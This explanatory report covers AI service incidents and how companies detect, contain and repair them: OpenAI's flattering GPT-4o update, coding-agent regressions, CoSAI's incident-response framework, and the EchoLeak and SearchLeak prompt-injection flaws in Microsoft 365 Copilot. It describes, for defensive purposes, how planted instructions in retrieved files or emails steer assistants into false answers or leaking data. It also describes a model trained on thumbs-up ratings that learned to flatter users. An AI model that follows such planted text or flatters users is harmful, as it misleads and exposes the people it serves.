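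OpenAI chose to release the model despite its testers' unease, because the A/B test results were favorable. It later called the decision wrong. Its account uses "we" and does not name the person or committee responsible. The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed. It relied on thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences between answers, and usage, while the new training signal rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings. Training the model to please users in this way could be expected to improve its test results.

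OpenAI staff monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. That was twice the limit in the Future of Life Institute's criteria, even though the old version was ready.

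### The statistics of small regressions

A regression can be real and still disappear in the noise of a test. Suppose the old version of a chatbot passes 80% of all the questions a company might ask it and the new version passes 78%. Any test uses only a sample of those questions, so both scores vary by chance. To detect the drop, the number of questions n for each version has to be about

n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p) / d²

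where p is the average pass rate and d is the drop. The value 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at the usual 5%. The value 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it will detect a drop of this size four times in five. The term p(1 − p) measures how much a single pass-or-fail result varies, and the 2 is there because both versions' scores are uncertain. With p = 0.79 and d = 0.02, n is about 6,500. Because d is squared, detecting a one-point drop takes about 25,600 questions per version.

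Anthropic's routing error had an even smaller effect in its first weeks, when it misrouted 0.8% of requests. If all of those requests had produced wrong answers, a pass rate of 80% would have fallen by 0.64 points, and detecting that drop would take about 62,000 questions for each version. Many misrouted requests probably got acceptable answers, which would make the actual drop smaller and harder to detect.

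The formula assumes that each version answers a separate set of questions. A team gets a much better comparison by giving both versions the same questions, as Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. Their method adapts a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Questions that both versions pass or both fail don't show which is better, so the engineer looks only at the "flips", the questions that just one version passes. If the versions are equally good, about half of the flips should favor each version.

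Suppose the old and new versions answer the same 2,000 questions and their results differ on 200. The new version fails 120 that the old one passed and passes 80 that the old one failed, so its pass rate is two points lower. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this unfavourable to the new one would occur about three times in a thousand. If each version had answered a separate set of 2,000 questions, the same gap would not be significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing replaces 2p(1 − p) in the sample-size formula with the share of questions on which the results differ. When that share is 10%, detecting a two-point drop takes about 2,000 questions.

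The Amazon researchers tried this test on versions of openly available models, using up to 25,282 questions. Harmless changes, such as running the same model again or moving it to different chips, flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of results because of rounding in the arithmetic. Storing some of the model's intermediate values as 8-bit numbers to save memory flipped 9.0% of results and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, which the test clearly identified as a regression. Another way of compressing the same model flipped 8.7% with no loss of accuracy, so an engineer who counted flips without checking their direction would have rejected both. Accuracy fell from 57% to 18% in a compressed version of one large model. Kübler and colleagues suspected a bug in the serving software, since the model did much better when they ran it with a different program.

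Pairing helps less when answers vary a lot. In the main tests, the models always chose the most probable token, whereas chatbots usually choose partly at random. When the researchers allowed some randomness on one set of questions, about 20% of results flipped. At that rate, detecting a two-point drop takes almost 4,000 questions, although repeating each question several times and averaging the scores would reduce the noise. Nearly half the questions in that set gave the same result in all ten randomised runs, and the researchers recommend dropping such questions when the only purpose is to look for a regression.

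Statistics cannot help with behaviour that no test question covers, which was OpenAI's problem with flattery. In a later case, the company's models, beginning with GPT-5.1, put more and more goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, as OpenAI recounts in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). A single mention did no harm, and no falling test score pointed to a particular change, so the habit grew over several versions before staff looked for its cause. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality and instructed its latest model to stop.

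### Later investigations of coding agents

Both companies later had to investigate their coding agents as well. Complaints about OpenAI's Codex increased around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025, although the company's main measurements showed nothing wrong. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team assigned a squad to work only on this investigation for a week. The squad proposed causes and tested them one by one. It compared versions of Codex, searched for links between hardware type and whether users came back, and reviewed more than 100 changes to the software that passes requests to the model.

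OpenAI found several small faults rather than one large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so the company removed it. Repeated summarising of long conversations made the agent less accurate. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in how the system restricted the model's choice of tokens made the model switch languages mid-sentence. The search was incomplete. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user, johnzfitch (2026), reports tracing another fault to a security measure that ran whenever Codex started. The measure had been in released versions since 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. The user reported the fault on 8 January 2026, with a way to reproduce it, and a fix followed the next day.

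Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026. One was on 4 March, when the company lowered the default amount of reasoning because the program sometimes seemed to freeze while the model thought. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting had made the model slightly less capable but much faster, which it judged a good trade. Users disagreed, and the company restored the old default on 7 April.

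On 26 March engineers tried to make it cheaper to resume a conversation that had been idle for an hour. Their change was meant to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, but a bug deleted it again at every turn, so the agent lost its record of why it had made its edits. Human and automated reviewers had both approved the code. The bug appeared only in conversations left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when they later asked it to review the faulty code with the other code it needed for context, though the previous version, Opus 4.6, did not.

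The last change, on 16 April, added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no regression. Engineers then ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and found that the new instruction lowered scores on one test by 3%. They removed it on 20 April.

LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticised Anthropic for leaving customers without an explanation for seven weeks, during which many assumed that they were doing something wrong. The criticism is a little too broad, since Anthropic had explained the change of 4 March inside the program. It is fair about the reasoning bug, which users could notice only because the agent seemed forgetful. A company can tell customers that it is looking into complaints before it knows the cause. Anthropic had done so in September 2025, when it used its public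 status page to announce an investigation and then repairs before the postmortem was ready (Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025)).

### Incidents in Microsoft's AI services

Companies choose which incidents to explain in postmortems. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader sample from Microsoft's internal records, covering June 2020 to February 2024. The team collected hundreds of thousands of incidents in services such as Azure OpenAI, which rents GPT models to customers, and an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services. They read a smaller set of severe incidents in detail to classify causes and repairs.

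| Measure | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' alerts | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors detected | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate, in units Microsoft did not disclose | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Improvised repairs, as a share of all repairs | 22.4% | 54.7% |

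Mitigation means restoring the service, whether or not anyone has found the cause. Mitigation took about 1.7 times as long for the AI services, and was slower for every type of repair. Engineers worked faster when a monitor had alerted them, partly because the alerts often included a link to a troubleshooting guide.

The gap exists partly because the services were immature. Almost half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. Those tools can measure slow or failed requests but cannot recognise a bad answer. In 14.5% of the severe AI incidents, the main symptom was an invalid result, such as gibberish or a content filter that blocked harmless requests, and users often had to report these.

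Engineers seldom ended an incident by fixing code. Bugs caused 21.5% of the severe AI incidents, but code changes resolved only 7.6%. Improvised measures, such as limiting one customer's requests, were the most common remedy, at 22.4%. Another 19.7% of incidents ended by themselves, and rollbacks resolved 15.2%. Changes to settings resolved 13.0%, infrastructure work such as adding servers resolved 12.1%, and action by customers or partners resolved 10.0%. Writing and testing new code takes time, so engineers preferred to restore the service first and fix the code later.

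*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a newer Microsoft study, covers 156 severe incidents between April and June 2025. Monitors detected 74% of them. That may indicate progress since the earlier study, but the two samples differ in severity and in the services covered. About 28% of the incidents needed an urgent change to code or settings, while in 48% engineers only watched until the service recovered. In May, a quarter of the incidents took more than about 49 hours to mitigate.

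All 156 incidents in the newer study had an error code, most often the general code for a server failure. A model that answered promptly but flattered its users would not have produced an error code. The study is therefore useful for understanding overloaded and crashing servers, but much less useful for understanding the kind of fault that Anthropic and OpenAI took days or weeks to recognise.

### Tools for finding and reversing a bad change

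A maintenance team first needs to know exactly what produced a bad answer. It should give version numbers to the model, prompt, settings and serving software, and log the versions and chip type used for each request. Engineers can then group complaints by version or hardware and see whether one group stands out, often without reading any conversations. The Codex team linked feedback to hardware in this way during its investigation, and could then trace a reported conversation to the machine that had handled it. It also deleted more than 60 switches for optional features, because each one had multiplied the number of possible configurations.

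Prompts need the same care as code, because anyone who can edit one can change how the whole service behaves within minutes. After the April 2026 faults, Anthropic decided to run broad tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, to keep measuring the effect of individual lines, and to apply model-specific instructions only to the model they were meant for.

In a staged release, a change goes first to staff, then to a small share of users and then to everyone, with a pause at each stage to look for problems. The small share has to include enough users to reveal a fault. Suppose users mark 2% of answers with a thumbs-down and a fault raises this to 2.2%. By the formula above, a team would need about 80,000 answers from each of the old and new versions to detect the change. A large chatbot collects that many quickly, but a hospital's internal assistant might not collect them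 in a year. Each pause also has to last long enough for the fault to appear. Claude Code's reasoning bug, for example, appeared only after an hour of idleness. Staff are useful as early testers only if they use the same version as customers, so both companies moved more of their employees to the public version.

Tests should continue after release, on the servers that customers use. Anthropic adopted this practice after the routing error, which a test on a separate, correctly configured server could not have revealed. Some checks are simple, such as searching for Thai characters in replies to English questions, but others need human judgement. OpenAI may now block a release over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when the A/B results look good, and it planned to have volunteers try new versions and comment on them before release.

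User reports remain necessary because users try things that no tester has thought of. A feedback button also eases the privacy problem, since a person who submits a conversation is asking the company to read it. Someone then has to sort the reports. The Codex team was handling more than 100 a day, and it became permanent after the investigation.

Once a team suspects a change, it can roll back before it finds the full explanation, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This works only if the old model, prompt and software are still compatible. They can easily become incompatible, as in the August bug, when removing an old workaround exposed a fault that nobody knew it had been hiding. Engineers under pressure can also cause new errors. During a capacity shortage on 10 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) temporarily assigned incompatible servers to ChatGPT and had to withdraw them, which briefly disrupted another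 group of customers. A team that practises its rollback on systems as large as the live ones can find such incompatibilities beforehand and measure how long the rollback takes.

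## The Coalition for Secure AI's framework: written procedures for AI incidents

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)'s *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) contains written procedures for teams that suspect someone has tampered with an AI system. These cases are harder than OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, which involved no intruder, because a quick repair can destroy the evidence of who tampered with the system and what else they changed. CoSAI is an industry group, and its governing board approved the document in October 2025. The editors came from companies such as Cisco, IBM and Microsoft. The procedures cover chatbots, assistants that look up documents, and agents, and add to NIST's general guidance on incidents.

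### Who decides

CoSAI wants a response team to include engineers who know the model, data scientists who know how data reaches it, and security analysts with some knowledge of AI. The other members are lawyers, press officers, and managers from the part of the business that uses the system.

The framework includes a chart that divides the main tasks among the incident commander, AI engineers, lawyers and press officers. Being responsible for a task means doing it, and being accountable means having the final say. The AI engineer is responsible for declaring an incident and the incident commander is accountable, while lawyers and press officers only need to be told. The same roles apply to taking a model offline, except that lawyers also give advice. The engineer is both responsible and accountable for the technical investigation. Press officers are responsible for public statements, and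 lawyers are accountable for them.

CoSAI presents the chart as an example, and companies will need to adapt it. It has no column for the security operations center (SOC), whose staff will often see the alert first. An engineer accountable for the investigation may have to judge a system he or she built. A company also has to decide whether the engineer on duty overnight may switch off a model before reaching the commander or a lawyer.

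The framework also divides duties between suppliers and customers. The supplier is responsible for the model's robustness and safety training, the servers, and the standard safeguards. The customer controls the prompts and the information the model receives, filters the application's inputs and outputs, and detects incidents. A company that rents a model therefore can't rely on the supplier to notice a tampered file in the company's own library.

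CoSAI recommends that teams practise these roles in a tabletop exercise every quarter, with a different kind of scenario each time. Staff also do hands-on drills in which they search logs, contain a simulated attack and measure how long it takes.

### What to record

The framework lists twelve items of telemetry that help a team detect an incident and reconstruct it later.

| Field | Question it answers |
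|---|---|
| Time | In what order did things happen? |
| Identity | Which person or software account acted? |
| Prompt text | What did the user or program send to the model? |
| Output text | What did the model answer, and did it reveal anything secret? |
| Model name and version | Was an approved model running? |
| Token usage | Is somebody copying answers in bulk or trying to exhaust the service? |
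| Response time | Is the service overloaded? |
| Retrieved documents | Which files did the system fetch before answering? |
| Tool calls | Which programs did an agent operate? |
| Confidence score | How certain was the model of its output? |
| Drift measures | Have the inputs or outputs changed over time? |
| Trace and session numbers | Which entries in different logs belong to the same request or conversation? |

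Trace numbers make the other fields much more useful, because they connect a customer's question to the files, tools and model version behind the answer. CoSAI treats both a very low confidence score and an unusually high score on a manipulated input as possible signs of attack, so the score alone can't show whether an attack occurred.

The twelve fields do not include the version of the system prompt, which CoSAI lists elsewhere among the records to keep. They also omit the version of each retrieved document, which *SoK* includes. An investigator needs this version because a tampered file usually has the same name as the original.

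### Triage and containment

In triage, staff first confirm that the odd behaviour is a security incident, then classify it, work out which components, users and data it affects, and give it a priority. The criteria include how far the damage could spread, whether the law requires a report, and how the incident affects customers or patients. CoSAI suggests using AI to flag suspicious conversations and gather evidence, with people reviewing what it flags. Attackers can target these tools too, so investigators should consider running them in an isolated environment.

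Containment depends on how the system works. For a plain chatbot, CoSAI suggests stricter checks on inputs, content filters and a lower temperature, which makes the model's choice of words less random. Lowering the temperature is probably the weakest of these measures, since a model that reliably follows a planted instruction will still follow it at a lower setting. If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, staff also reset its memory, because a false instruction stored there could affect later users. For an assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), they quarantine the suspect source and check what the assistant retrieves. For an agent, they disable tools and tighten permissions. An agent that also retrieves documents needs a combination of these measures.

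Some of these steps, such as resetting a memory, erase evidence. CoSAI therefore wants staff to make forensic copies before containment, including of the document index and the model's weights. Staff should also write down every containment action and maintain a chain of custody, a record of who has held each piece of evidence. A company that rents its model can't copy the weights, but it can record the exact version and ask the supplier to preserve it.

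### An example: the tampered returns policy

The following imagined example adapts a scenario from the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), in which an instruction hidden in a list of frequently asked questions causes a call centre's assistant to state that all returns are free. In the original, nobody finds the cause and the company returns the project to the trial stage, but a company with good records could achieve a better outcome.

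At 14:00, call-centre staff report that the assistant is promising free returns, although customers normally pay the postage. A security analyst confirms with the manager who owns the returns policy that it has not changed. An engineer checks that the model and the system prompt are the same as the day before. The commander declares an incident, and the engineer sends all questions about returns to human staff while the assistant continues to answer others. Leaving the assistant running is risky until the team knows how many files are affected. If it could issue refunds or open customer accounts, the commander would do better to suspend it completely.

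The engineer then searches the output text for promises of free returns and finds 60, the earliest at 11:50. The engineer uses their trace numbers to look up the documents the assistant retrieved each time. The assistant had retrieved version 7 of the questions-and-answers file for all 60, while its correct answers from the previous day used version 6. The file's change log shows that a software account saved version 7 at 11:42. Version 7's hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, differs from that of the last version the manager approved.

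The timing makes version 7 the most likely cause of the false answers but does not prove it. To test this, the engineer sets up an isolated copy of the assistant and asks the same questions many times with each version. Meanwhile, the analyst looks for other files the account has changed, since repairing only one might leave the rest of the attack in place.

Before anyone edits or deletes anything, the team makes copies of the following items.

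| Item to copy | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| Every version of the file, with its change history | It shows what changed, when, and under which account |
| The passages that the system extracted from the file | The model read these, and they may include text that a person viewing the page would not see |
| The search index | It shows what the assistant could retrieve at the time |
| Prompts, original answers and trace numbers | They show what the assistant told each customer |
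| System prompt, settings and model version | Engineers need them to test the suspected cause under the same conditions |
| Login records for the software account | They may show how the intruder got in |

The team calculates a hash for each copy so it can later prove that nobody has altered the evidence. CoSAI puts copying before containment, whereas the response plan in *SoK* starts by isolating the system and cancelling its credentials. In this case the team can block the suspect file from search results straight away, because a block changes neither the file nor the index.

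Investigators have to keep the original answers because, as CoSAI points out, a rerun may differ. Suppose the tampered passage leads to a false promise in 30% of attempts. A single rerun would have a 70% chance of giving the correct answer, and five reruns would all be correct about one time in six. Reruns help estimate how often the fault occurs, but they cannot show what the assistant told a particular customer at 11:50.

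Once the copies are safe, the team quarantines version 7 and every other file the account has changed since the last check, then disables the account. If the assistant stores memories of its conversations, the team isolates those dated 11:42 or later, because they may contain the false policy.

Deleting the file may not repair the assistant, because passages from the file can stay in the search index. To build the index, a program splits each document into passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The assistant then looks for passages whose embeddings are close to that of the question. CoSAI recommends regenerating the embeddings from documents that people have checked. The team restores version 6, confirms its hash and builds a new index beside the old one, then checks that the new index contains nothing from version 7.

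A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since somebody approved it. *SoK* warns that hashing files on arrival cannot stop a document that was already poisoned, so the manager also has to read the restored text.

Before reopening, the team asks the 60 original questions five times each and checks all 300 answers. If 1% of answers were still wrong, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding no errors is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, though the evidence is somewhat weaker because repeats of the same question are not fully independent.

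The team also runs its usual test questions to check that the repair has not damaged other answers. These questions would not be enough by themselves, because in one research attack that CoSAI describes, planted records reduced accuracy on ordinary questions by at most 1%. Finally, a tester tries to repeat the attack by saving a harmless, marked change through a similar account, which the document store should reject.

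CoSAI recommends restoring service in stages, with approval from senior managers at the main ones and closer monitoring than usual. The lawyers must decide whether to honour the promises made to the 60 customers.

A review within one or two weeks of the repair looks for weaknesses in the system without blaming individuals. Each improvement gets an owner and a deadline. In this case, the main question would be why a software account could change a policy without anyone's approval. An inventory of non-human identities would at least show who was responsible for the account. The 60 questions become a permanent test.

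### In-Q-Tel's and Japan's guides

In the In-Q-Tel guidebook, Brennen recommends a short-term containment plan. For the call centre, this plan might name the person who can redirect questions about returns and list the approved answers that staff should use in the meantime. CoSAI also recommends standard fallback arrangements, but it organises most of its containment advice by type of system. A general instruction to quarantine the data source would not give the engineer on duty a way to keep this call centre running without it.

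Brennen lists nine topics for an organisation's incident policy. Four cover who takes part, who makes decisions, who is accountable for the response, and who will revise the policy. The other five cover how to rank incidents, how to reproduce and verify them, when to watch and when to intervene, how to maintain the chain of custody, and how to communicate during and after the incident.

CoSAI says little about whether to watch an intruder or intervene, and mentions deceiving attackers to gather intelligence only as one type of playbook. Watching may reveal other accounts the intruder controls, but the damage continues in the meantime. In the returns example, each false answer could cost money, so there would be little reason to wait.

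In-Q-Tel's exercises also cover failures without an attacker. In one hour-long role-play, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting fake videos while officials are relying on it to judge a video with serious geopolitical consequences. CoSAI's exercises use attack cases, and its detailed workflow is mostly about security, although its summary lists bias and drift as types of incident.

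The Japan AI Safety Institute focuses on the emergency itself, from detection to recovery. It rates a system on observability, which is how well staff can follow its state, its data and the basis for its decisions, and controllability, which is how well they can stop or change what it does. Staff who can control a system but not observe it shut down more of it than necessary because they do not know which part to stop. If they can observe it but not control it, they may understand the problem but be unable to contain it.

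For RAG systems, the institute advises recording the sources and prompt behind every output, making it possible to isolate the retrieval component, and preparing a way to continue without it. Continuing without retrieval needs care, because the call centre's assistant would have to guess the returns policy without its documents. A small set of approved answers would be safer, and the institute's own scenario uses one in its successful version.

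Unlike CoSAI, the Japan AI Safety Institute does not divide tasks among job roles in its summary edition, which it says is not a list of best practices. It focuses more on cooperation between companies. In the returns scenario, one company supplies the model, another adapts it and a third runs the assistant. Neither of the first two finds anything wrong on its side. The institute wants suppliers to share a machine-readable list of each system's components and data, which would help the third company find the cause. The successful outcomes are also imagined, and some depend on an auditing AI that finds the cause promptly.

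### Weaknesses of the framework

Four of CoSAI's five case studies describe published research attacks, although each has a table headed "Real World Cases". They explain how researchers manipulated ChatGPT's answers, planted false memories in agents, or changed the labels on items in a recommendation system. They are useful for choosing defences but contain almost nothing about how a response team noticed an attack, who made the decisions, or how long the recovery took.

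The fifth case is a real breach at the American bank Capital One in 2019, but it did not involve an attack on an AI model. The intruder took data on more than 106 million people from the bank's cloud storage. The bank had logs, but no alarm went off, and it learned of the breach from an outsider. According to CoSAI, the bank had formally adopted NIST's cybersecurity framework but did not enforce some of its controls. A company could also adopt CoSAI's procedures without enforcing them.

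The six sample playbooks are also unfinished. They are meant to follow CACAO, a standard format that lets software carry out some steps automatically. Five of them use a playbook type and a kind of decision step that do not appear in CoSAI's summary of the standard, so a program that follows the standard strictly would probably reject them. The sample closest to the returns example quarantines an item, has a person review it, rebuilds the index and logs the incident. It has no step for copying evidence or testing before reopening, although the main text calls for both.

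CoSAI lists "Rogue Agentic AI" among its incident types, but all six of its sample playbooks deal with attackers. None covers a control incident, in which an agent breaches its limits without an attacker's involvement. A team could still follow the framework's general advice to disable the agent's tools and preserve its records, but it would have to write the rest of the procedure itself.

Recording every prompt and answer is expensive and intrusive, though the expense may be manageable for a text assistant. An assistant that gives 100,000 answers a day, each with 4 kilobytes of question and answer and 10 kilobytes of retrieved text, produces 1.4 gigabytes of logs a day. Recording each retrieved document's name and version instead of its text would save about 70% of that, provided the company keeps the old versions. Agents that work for hours can produce far larger logs.

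Privacy is the harder problem. Employees and customers may type medical details, complaints about colleagues or trade secrets into an assistant, which makes the log another valuable target for thieves. But strict privacy rules can also slow an investigation, as they did Anthropic's in 2025.

CoSAI acknowledges that its forensic advice describes what to do "when there are no constraints". To address this, it recommends putting privacy controls on prompt logs, deciding during system design which records to keep, and deleting old records on a schedule. It also says staff should remove personal data from incident reports before sharing them. These recommendations are sensible, but the framework does not suggest how long to keep any records.

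*SoK* recommends storing hashes of tool inputs and results. A hash can later confirm that a copy is genuine, but nobody can recover the original text from it. A company could keep the full text for, for example, 30 days and suspend deletion once it declares an incident. It would still lose the full-text evidence of any attack it discovered more than 30 days afterward.

### What organisations have reported doing

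The best available survey of responses to AI incidents uses news reports. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, with one article representing each entry. A language model, GPT-5-mini, listed the actions reported in each article, then assigned each entry up to five categories. It found no response in 2,803 entries, and a formatting error removed nine more, which left 6,893.

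The table gives the number of entries in four of the 32 categories. The totals and percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Reported response | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor | Total | Share of 6,893 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating the incident | 482 | 399 | 1,369 | 2,250 | 33% |
| Reporting the incident | 474 | 362 | 1,327 | 2,163 | 31% |
| Action by courts or law enforcement | 253 | 269 | 1,113 | 1,635 | 24% |
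| Training and support | 186 | 131 | 655 | 972 | 14% |

Organisations restricted or withdrew a system, or limited where people could use it, in 20% to 25% of the classified entries, depending on the database. Denials and other defensive responses appeared in 3% to 4%. Popchanovska and colleagues think the second figure is too low, because a company that stays silent or delays seldom gives journalists anything to report.

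The technical work has the same problem, because a repaired index or a retrained model is usually not public, while a lawsuit is. The survey therefore does not show how often companies preserve evidence or test a system before reopening it. It also counts both promises and completed actions, and can count an event twice if it appears in two databases. In a check of 375 extracted statements, another model judged 87% to be faithful to the article. GPT-5-mini received only the category names, so "incident investigation" may include inquiries by police or regulators as well as a company's own.

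The 2,803 entries without a response do not necessarily mean that organisations did nothing, since some of those articles did not describe an AI incident. The share also ranged from 5% in the AI Incident Database to 35% in the OECD monitor, which suggests that it depends largely on how each database selects its articles.

Outsiders can force a company to respond to an AI incident. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data after a breach, and gave it 20 days to report what it had done. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it that spring after correcting several of the violations. In another case, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his journey. The airline said it would update the chatbot but refused the refund. A tribunal in British Columbia then ordered it to pay about C$812, rejecting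 its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

The survey does not measure whether any response worked, and evidence about playbooks in particular is scarce. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, ranked frameworks and playbooks for incident response third among AI security projects for cost-effectiveness. They did not place them in the top ten for importance. Fourteen experts at a workshop rated the importance of each project, and seven others estimated the effort it would take. The researchers also counted existing efforts and calculated

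cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term lowers a project's score if many people are already working on it. Before averaging, the researchers converted the five importance ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a few top ratings could raise a project's score considerably. Incident response averaged 11.5 for importance and scored 1.00 for cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI averaged 46.9 for importance. The published ranking leaves out auditing protocols, which scored 1.74 in the appendix and would have moved playbooks down to fourth.

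The ranking comes from so few experts that small differences in rank mean little. It still suggests that playbooks are a fairly cheap improvement, though the experts considered other projects more important. Gekker and colleagues want separate playbooks for suppliers, for the companies that use their models and for regulators, and recommend validating them in studies and exercises before organisations adopt them widely.

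## EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot: repairing a prompt injection flaw

CoSAI's procedures assume that a company can copy, isolate and rebuild an AI system after an attack. Customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot could do none of this in 2025, when researchers found a serious flaw in the assistant. Copilot works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It runs on Microsoft's servers and answers questions by searching the user's emails, files and chats.

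The researchers, from a start-up called Aim Security, named the flaw EchoLeak. It let an outsider extract private company data by emailing a Copilot user, who did not have to click on anything.

### From report to disclosure

According to Goldman's (2025) Fortune article, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of security flaws in the company's products. Microsoft attempted a repair in April but discovered related problems in May. It finished the repair that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim had agreed to wait for the repair before publishing its findings, which it did on 11 June. Microsoft published an entry for the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, the same day in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue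 of software flaws.

Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a repair. One reason was the time it took to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. A list of who maintains the assistant's prompts, filters, search and display could shorten that step. However, Microsoft had to change only its own service, so nobody had to coordinate repairs among several suppliers.

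Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the catalogue entry with later additions, includes an assessment by the US agency CISA, which listed no exploitation three days after disclosure. Microsoft ran the whole service, so it was in the best position to know, but its statement to Fortune did not explain how it had checked.

### How the repair differed from an ordinary patch

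| Step | Software on a customer's own computers | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Report | A researcher tells the supplier privately | Aim told Microsoft privately |
| Repair | The supplier writes and tests a patch | Microsoft changed its own service |
| Release | The supplier offers the patch to customers, often on a fixed monthly date | Microsoft applied the change for its customers |
| Installation | Each customer finds the affected machines and installs the patch | Customers installed nothing |
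| Check | The customer looks up the version number or runs a scanner | Customers had no way to check |
| Public notice | It tells customers to act | It told customers that the repair was complete |

Microsoft's *Anatomy of a Cloud Service Security Update* (2022) explains that a repair to a hosted service reaches every user at once, whereas some customers are always slow to install an ordinary patch. Microsoft's engineers look for variants of a flaw before they release the repair, and they review the response afterwards.

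The disadvantage is that customers have to rely on what the supplier tells them. Chin and Seifried (2018), in *CVE and Cloud Services, Part 2*, point out that security teams normally confirm a flaw by checking which version of a program is running, but cloud providers seldom publish version numbers. The EchoLeak entry gives only a dash for the affected version. Customers also can't weigh the risk of continuing to use a service if they don't know about the flaw. Copilot's customers didn't know about EchoLeak for about five months, although an earlier announcement would also have alerted attackers.

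Cloud providers used to say nothing about flaws that required no action from customers. In June 2024, Microsoft announced in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) that it would publish vulnerability entries for critical flaws even when customers did not need to act. Microsoft therefore published the EchoLeak entry only for transparency, as heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* notes. The entry still gave security teams a reason to search their logs and reconsider what Copilot could read.

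### Later flaws of the same kind

The repair closed one route into Copilot, but prompt injection remained possible. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, said in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* that a dozen other products had already had similar flaws. He traced them to a combination of three things: access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. An assistant that lacks any one of these cannot leak data in this way.

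Copilot still had all three in 2026. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, a flaw that the security firm Varonis found in Copilot's company-wide search. SearchLeak combined prompt injection with two older kinds of web flaw and required the victim to click a link. Varonis had earlier found a similar flaw in the consumer version of Copilot, and Microsoft took from August 2025 to January 2026 to repair it. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the SearchLeak notice of 4 June, again says that the company has fully dealt with the flaw, that nobody exploited it and that customers don't need to do anything.

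### Which AI faults count as vulnerabilities

Microsoft introduced a severity scale for AI flaws in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (August 2023). All text that a model reads is there to influence its answer, so influence alone does not make an injection a vulnerability. Microsoft (2025) counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it affects security, for example by exposing a user's data or causing an action that the user did not intend. The table gives examples from Microsoft's current scale.

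| Fault | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Injection that steals another user's data or performs privileged actions for that user, without a click | Critical |
| The same, but the user has to click at least once | Important |
| Copying a confidential model by studying its answers | Critical |
| Reconstructing confidential records from the training data | Important |
| Making a service reveal its system prompt | Not a vulnerability |
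| Harmful or misleading content | Separate review, with no severity rating |

Under its 2024 bounty rules, Microsoft usually paid nothing for reports of an injection that affected only the person who wrote it (Microsoft). This keeps attention on attacks that affect other people. But a fault can be expensive even if no data is stolen and no user's account is misused. The false promises of free returns in the call-centre example might not qualify for a bounty, so a company also needs its own criteria.

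Catalogue entries also carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. GCVE's copy shows that Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, while NIST's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both rated the ease of exploitation at 3.9. Microsoft rated the impact at 4.7, because it judged that an attacker could also alter some data and that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component. NIST assumed neither and rated the impact at 3.6. The system adds the two numbers and, if the damage can spread, multiplies the sum by 1.08:

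Microsoft: (3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08 ≈ 9.3

NIST: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

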